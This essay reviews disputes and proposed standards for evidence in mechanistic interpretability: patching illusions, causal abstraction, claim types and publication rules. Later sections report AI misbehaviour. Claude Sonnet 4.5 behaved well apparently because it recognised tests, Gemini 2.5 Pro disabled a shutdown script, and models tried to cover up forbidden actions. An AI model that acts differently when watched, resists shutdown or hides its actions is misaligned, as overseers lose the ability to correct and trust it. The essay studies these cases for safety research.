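Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small's name task. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the MLP at layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after it. The figures give the average reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead on average:

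| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

All three patches worked in the residual stream, where the disconnected part could only be approximated. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the right answer. A direction with a stronger effect could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones.

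Makelov and colleagues also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction, and that this intervention almost stops working when the direction's disconnected part is removed. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues themselves treat the third hidden value as the faithful direction in the small network. But when Wu, Geiger and colleagues remove its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects the faithful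 direction.

Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving it short. If it is restored to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5. But the illusory direction then gives 5 as well. The test can't separate the two directions in this network because the network has only one output number, so removing the disconnected part always leaves the same direction. The dispute therefore depends on the evidence from real models.

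Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in the lead can look impressive even when the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure because several parts contribute to the answer, so one part can matter without changing it alone. The figures fit both views, since the right name typically leads by 3.5 logits, or odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, still in its favor.

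Another objection is that in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where they tested on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

The two teams agree about GPT-2 more than their argument suggests. Both found the information about name order in the residual stream and almost none in the MLP. A researcher who had seen only the 46.7% could have given a convincing but wrong explanation of the MLP's role. Patching the whole layer or counting changed answers would have revealed the error.

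### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers often want to show that a network follows a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind such claims. As with the XOR network, researchers intervene on a step in the algorithm and on the matching part of the network by swapping in values from other inputs. They then count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. To find the matching part, they use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations so that each step has its own coordinates. Most researchers allow only linear maps.

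Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this limit the test can always succeed. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect match on every swap of values that real inputs produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
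3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, an activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and then pick an activation that makes the network output it. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

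The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. Linear maps gave a near-perfect match only in the fully trained model.

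The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low. The maps had scored perfectly on other held-out sentences, but those sentences used names from the training data. Held-out data therefore have to differ from the training data in a way that would expose memorisation.

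The theorem doesn't apply if maps are restricted to linear ones, but that restriction assumes that the network encodes information linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned some of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features. They say that other cases require weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so.

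A newer proposal is to limit claims to the concepts that the data can separate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under stated assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them.

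### Which causal claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three levels of causal claim, using a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses some requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the layer computes refusal |
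| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change works for that prompt | Whether it works for other prompts |

They argue that researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. For example, ablating a circuit may change behaviour on the tested prompts. This supports a claim about the effect of that ablation, but researchers may conclude that the circuit is the key cause of the behaviour.

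Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about single prompts largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for simple edits, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. A claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is much harder to test, because someone first has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

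## Setting standards for published claims

Interpretability papers rarely state what kind of claim they are making, which makes it easy to claim more than the evidence supports. "This is a date neuron" could mean that the neuron is active on dates, that the model needs it to handle dates, or that training built it for that purpose. A journal or laboratory could ask authors to choose one meaning and supply evidence for it.

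In educational testing, Michael Kane argued in 2013 that only a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores can be valid, not the test itself, and that more ambitious claims need more evidence. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) builds on Kane's work and adds that the limits of a finding should still apply after publication. In interpretability, people can easily drop the words "on this dataset" when they present a paper's claim in a talk.

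### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Rival to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| This part responds to X | Correct predictions of its activation on held-out text, including near misses, and a comparison with random networks | It responds to something that usually accompanies X |
| The behaviour depends on this part | Ablation or patching, with similar parts as controls | Any damage of this size would have the same effect |
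| The network uses this algorithm | Interventions on each step, using new inputs on which rival algorithms disagree | Another algorithm gives the same answers |
| Training produced this part because it helps | Retraining without the supposed benefit, and a control that loses the same amount of other training | The part is a by-product or formed for another use |

Suppose a team finds a neuron whose top examples all mention 1996, 2004 or some other leap year, and names it the leap-year neuron. American presidential elections and the Summer Olympics usually fall in the same years, so most text can't show which of the three the neuron responds to. The years 1900 and 1604 can help distinguish them. 1900 had an election and an Olympics but wasn't a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they divide by 400. 1604 was a leap year but had neither event. If the neuron is active on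 1900 and inactive on 1604, the label is wrong.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same problem in a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then stand for doctors or for men. Only the first would suggest bias in the model, and more text of the same kind can't show which one the neuron stands for.

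The team's second claim is that the model's answers about the length of February depend on the neuron. The team predicts that ablating the neuron will reduce accuracy on leap years by at least 30 percentage points, and that ablating any of 20 similarly active neurons will reduce it by less than five. The claim fails if ablating the other neurons reduces accuracy as much. It also fails if ablating the original neuron hardly changes accuracy and no other part of the model has compensated. If the model gets worse at all questions about dates, the answers do depend on the neuron, but "leap-year neuron" is a misleading name for it.

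The third claim is that the network follows the calendar rule, under which a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. A rival explanation is that the network has memorised a list of leap years. Correct answers on unusual years such as 2732 can be evidence against memorisation, but they don't show which steps the network takes. So the team runs the model on 1996 and replaces the activations that supposedly represent "this is a century year" with those from a run on 1900. If the network follows the rule, it should now give February 28 days. If it still answers 29, the team has the algorithm wrong, even though the first two claims may be true.

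The last claim is that training produced the neuron because it helps with questions about February. The team retrains the model, excluding every token that depends on the length of February from the loss, and trains a control model that excludes the same number of random tokens. It then searches both models for any neuron that passes the first test, because the original neuron's position doesn't carry over to a new network. If such neurons are equally common in both, the claim fails. The neuron may have formed because it helps with code that handles dates, and answers about February came to rely on it later, which biologists would call an exaptation.

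### Rules for papers and safety reports

A journal could require authors to state which kind of claim each main result supports and which result would have refuted that claim. Authors would also report whether they wrote this down before seeing the data, and how many parts of the model and how many analyses they tried. The journal could still publish claims without this evidence, labelled as exploratory.

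Safety reports should also say what would happen if an explanation were wrong, because someone will act on it. Suppose a developer releases a model partly because its "deception" feature stayed inactive during testing. That decision assumes the feature activates whenever the model deceives, which a list of the examples that activate it most strongly can't show. Lan and colleagues warn of a known problem, absorption, in which a feature fails to respond to some cases of its concept because a more specific feature responds instead. They recommend checking how many real cases a feature catches, which a developer would need to do before treating an inactive feature as reassuring.

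### Three proposals

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask how to choose between two explanations of the same network. They first require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could fail. They then compare explanations by "virtues" such as simplicity and success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made.

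One of these virtues is being hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose the label "French text" takes 20 bits to state and gives the observed activations a log probability of −100, for a score of −120. Changing it to "French text and some surnames" adds 12 bits and improves the log probability to −95. The score falls to −127, so the exception isn't worth adding.

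The formula usefully penalises patched-up explanations, but it measures fit to data the team already has. A team could reach a maximum by editing its label after every miss. Requiring explanations to succeed on new data therefore protects better against hindsight.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits poorly on that requirement and think compact proofs are promising. Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, used compact proofs to guarantee a network's accuracy on shuffles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

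Lee and colleagues want interpretability to become a way of evaluating models, which they say requires falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders, for example, fail on reproducibility. In one case they cite, a "refusal" feature found using chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. These are broad ratings of methods, so a particular claim can be better or worse supported than its method's rating suggests.

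Lan and colleagues focus more on who checks a claim and when. They propose a public platform where people can post replications, failed attempts and small corrections at any time. The platform would also record which results each claim depends on, so it could alert everyone following a claim if one of those results turned out to be false. Guidelines would develop from these discussions and stay open to revision.

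They warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", as their own worked example shows. In it, auditors examine an imaginary study of a model that reads patients' symptoms and flags possible heart attacks. The study's prompts and baselines are sound, and its main results reproduce on new data. An audit that stopped there would have approved it. But the study measures success only by the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several of the supposedly important parts have little effect or push the other way.

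The dispute over shuffle networks is a good argument for continuing review. Both 2023 papers had passed peer review. Researchers introduced compact proofs only in 2024, so no rule in 2023 could have required the test that later exposed the gaps. The proposal's weakness is that it needs many volunteers, and Lan and colleagues say they have not yet recruited any. They hope public profiles and credit for small contributions will attract volunteers.

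### Strict tests before publication

The case for testing explanations before publication is strongest when other people will rely on claims they can't check. A hospital or regulator can't see the rounds of guessing behind a circuit diagram, and a later correction may not reach everyone who used the diagram. Requiring these tests gives the work to the people who know the experiment best.

Psychology offers some evidence about what such a rule might change. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 Registered Reports. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

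The format may not account for the whole difference. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers may have chosen because they doubted the original finding. But even among the reports that were not replications, only half supported the first hypothesis. Researchers also choose whether to use the format, and they may prefer it for risky ideas because the journal will publish the paper whatever the result. A lower share of positive results also does not prove that the remaining positive results are true.

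Journals would also need to adapt the format for interpretability, since a team could run an open model before submitting its plan. They could reduce this problem by accepting the plan first and then having a third party choose the model or the test inputs.

### Freedom to explore

Strict rules could stop researchers from publishing strange observations that nobody yet knows how to test. A commenter on Google DeepMind's interpretability plans argued that important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used.

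Lan and colleagues partly agree. They think the field benefited from starting free-form but now has enough experience to begin drafting standards. They believe that if it waits, the body of work will become too large and varied to organise.

Labelling exploratory findings as untested would settle much of this disagreement. A paper that says "we noticed this pattern and have not tested it" does little harm, and another team can test the idea. The label has to be prominent, though, because readers may remember a striking picture and forget the caution. Journals would also have to value exploratory papers, or authors would have a reason to present exploratory work as tests.

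### Judging by practical use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests connected to a real safety goal. They say that researchers easily fool themselves and that their own work on sparse autoencoders used a poor measure of success. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations, without learning what that accuracy was good for. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which they found to be mostly false.

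Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some of the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "evaluation awareness" from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. This finding mattered to a real decision about a model and didn't require understanding the whole network.

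By December 2026, Anthropic's team had made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. If those problems are urgent, a partly understood tool that works now may be more useful than a complete explanation in ten years.

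Practical success is better evidence that an explanation is useful than that it is true. Suppose the neuron labeled "leap year" actually responds to US presidential election years, and the model wrongly says that February 1900 had 29 days. A developer who trusts the label suppresses the neuron, and the model then correctly answers 28. This seems to confirm the label, but the model may now deny that there was an election in 1900. Similarly, edits to facts stored in a model have worked even in layers that supposedly didn't store those facts.

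Nanda and colleagues' own case of a model resisting shutdown can also be explained in more than one way. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. After reading its written reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. We would expect this from a confused model, but a model that preferred to finish its work and gave way only to a direct order might have done the same. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to test instructions that are clear but less forceful.

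Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception. They also accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, which is close to what people who want strict tests propose. But they allow researchers to choose a proxy task after having their insight. This is reasonable for deciding whether to continue a project. Success on such a task is weaker evidence for an explanation, though, because researchers can pick a task they expect the explanation to pass.

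Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders can also do well in training without producing true descriptions. Their training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the original activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so they used independent methods to check what the tool found in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Such checks matter most when a company publishes its account of why a model misbehaved, because outsiders can seldom repeat the investigation.

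### Whether short explanations exist

All these standards assume that some correct explanation is short enough to test. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A leading model's weights take up terabytes, more than a billion times as much as a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Shortening an explanation also tends to remove unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that explaining leads people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

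This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against short explanations of single behaviours. The calendar rule takes one sentence, and a huge network could follow it while also doing thousands of other things. But exceptions matter, as the year 1900 shows, so researchers should state which inputs a published claim covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model in which researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

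Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons, such as a direction for honesty, and to use them to control the model. This avoids tracing every step of the model's computation, but a claim that a direction represents honesty still needs the same controls as a claim about a refusal direction.

### What conferences, laboratories and regulators require

Lan and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability has no "widely enforced standards" for auditing experiments. They believe that leading researchers check their work rigorously, but that nothing ensures this across the wider field. Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has required a checklist that covers matters such as limitations, reproducibility and error bars. The checklist applies to papers on every subject and doesn't require random-network baselines or registered predictions.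 A NeurIPS workshop in 2020 reviewed experimental plans before researchers had results, but the main conference has not made this a condition of acceptance.

Regulators mostly leave the method open too. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. According to Lan and colleagues, the accompanying guidance acknowledges that the law doesn't make clear how much transparency is required. A company could therefore offer an explanation that reads well without showing that it had passed any of the tests in the table above.
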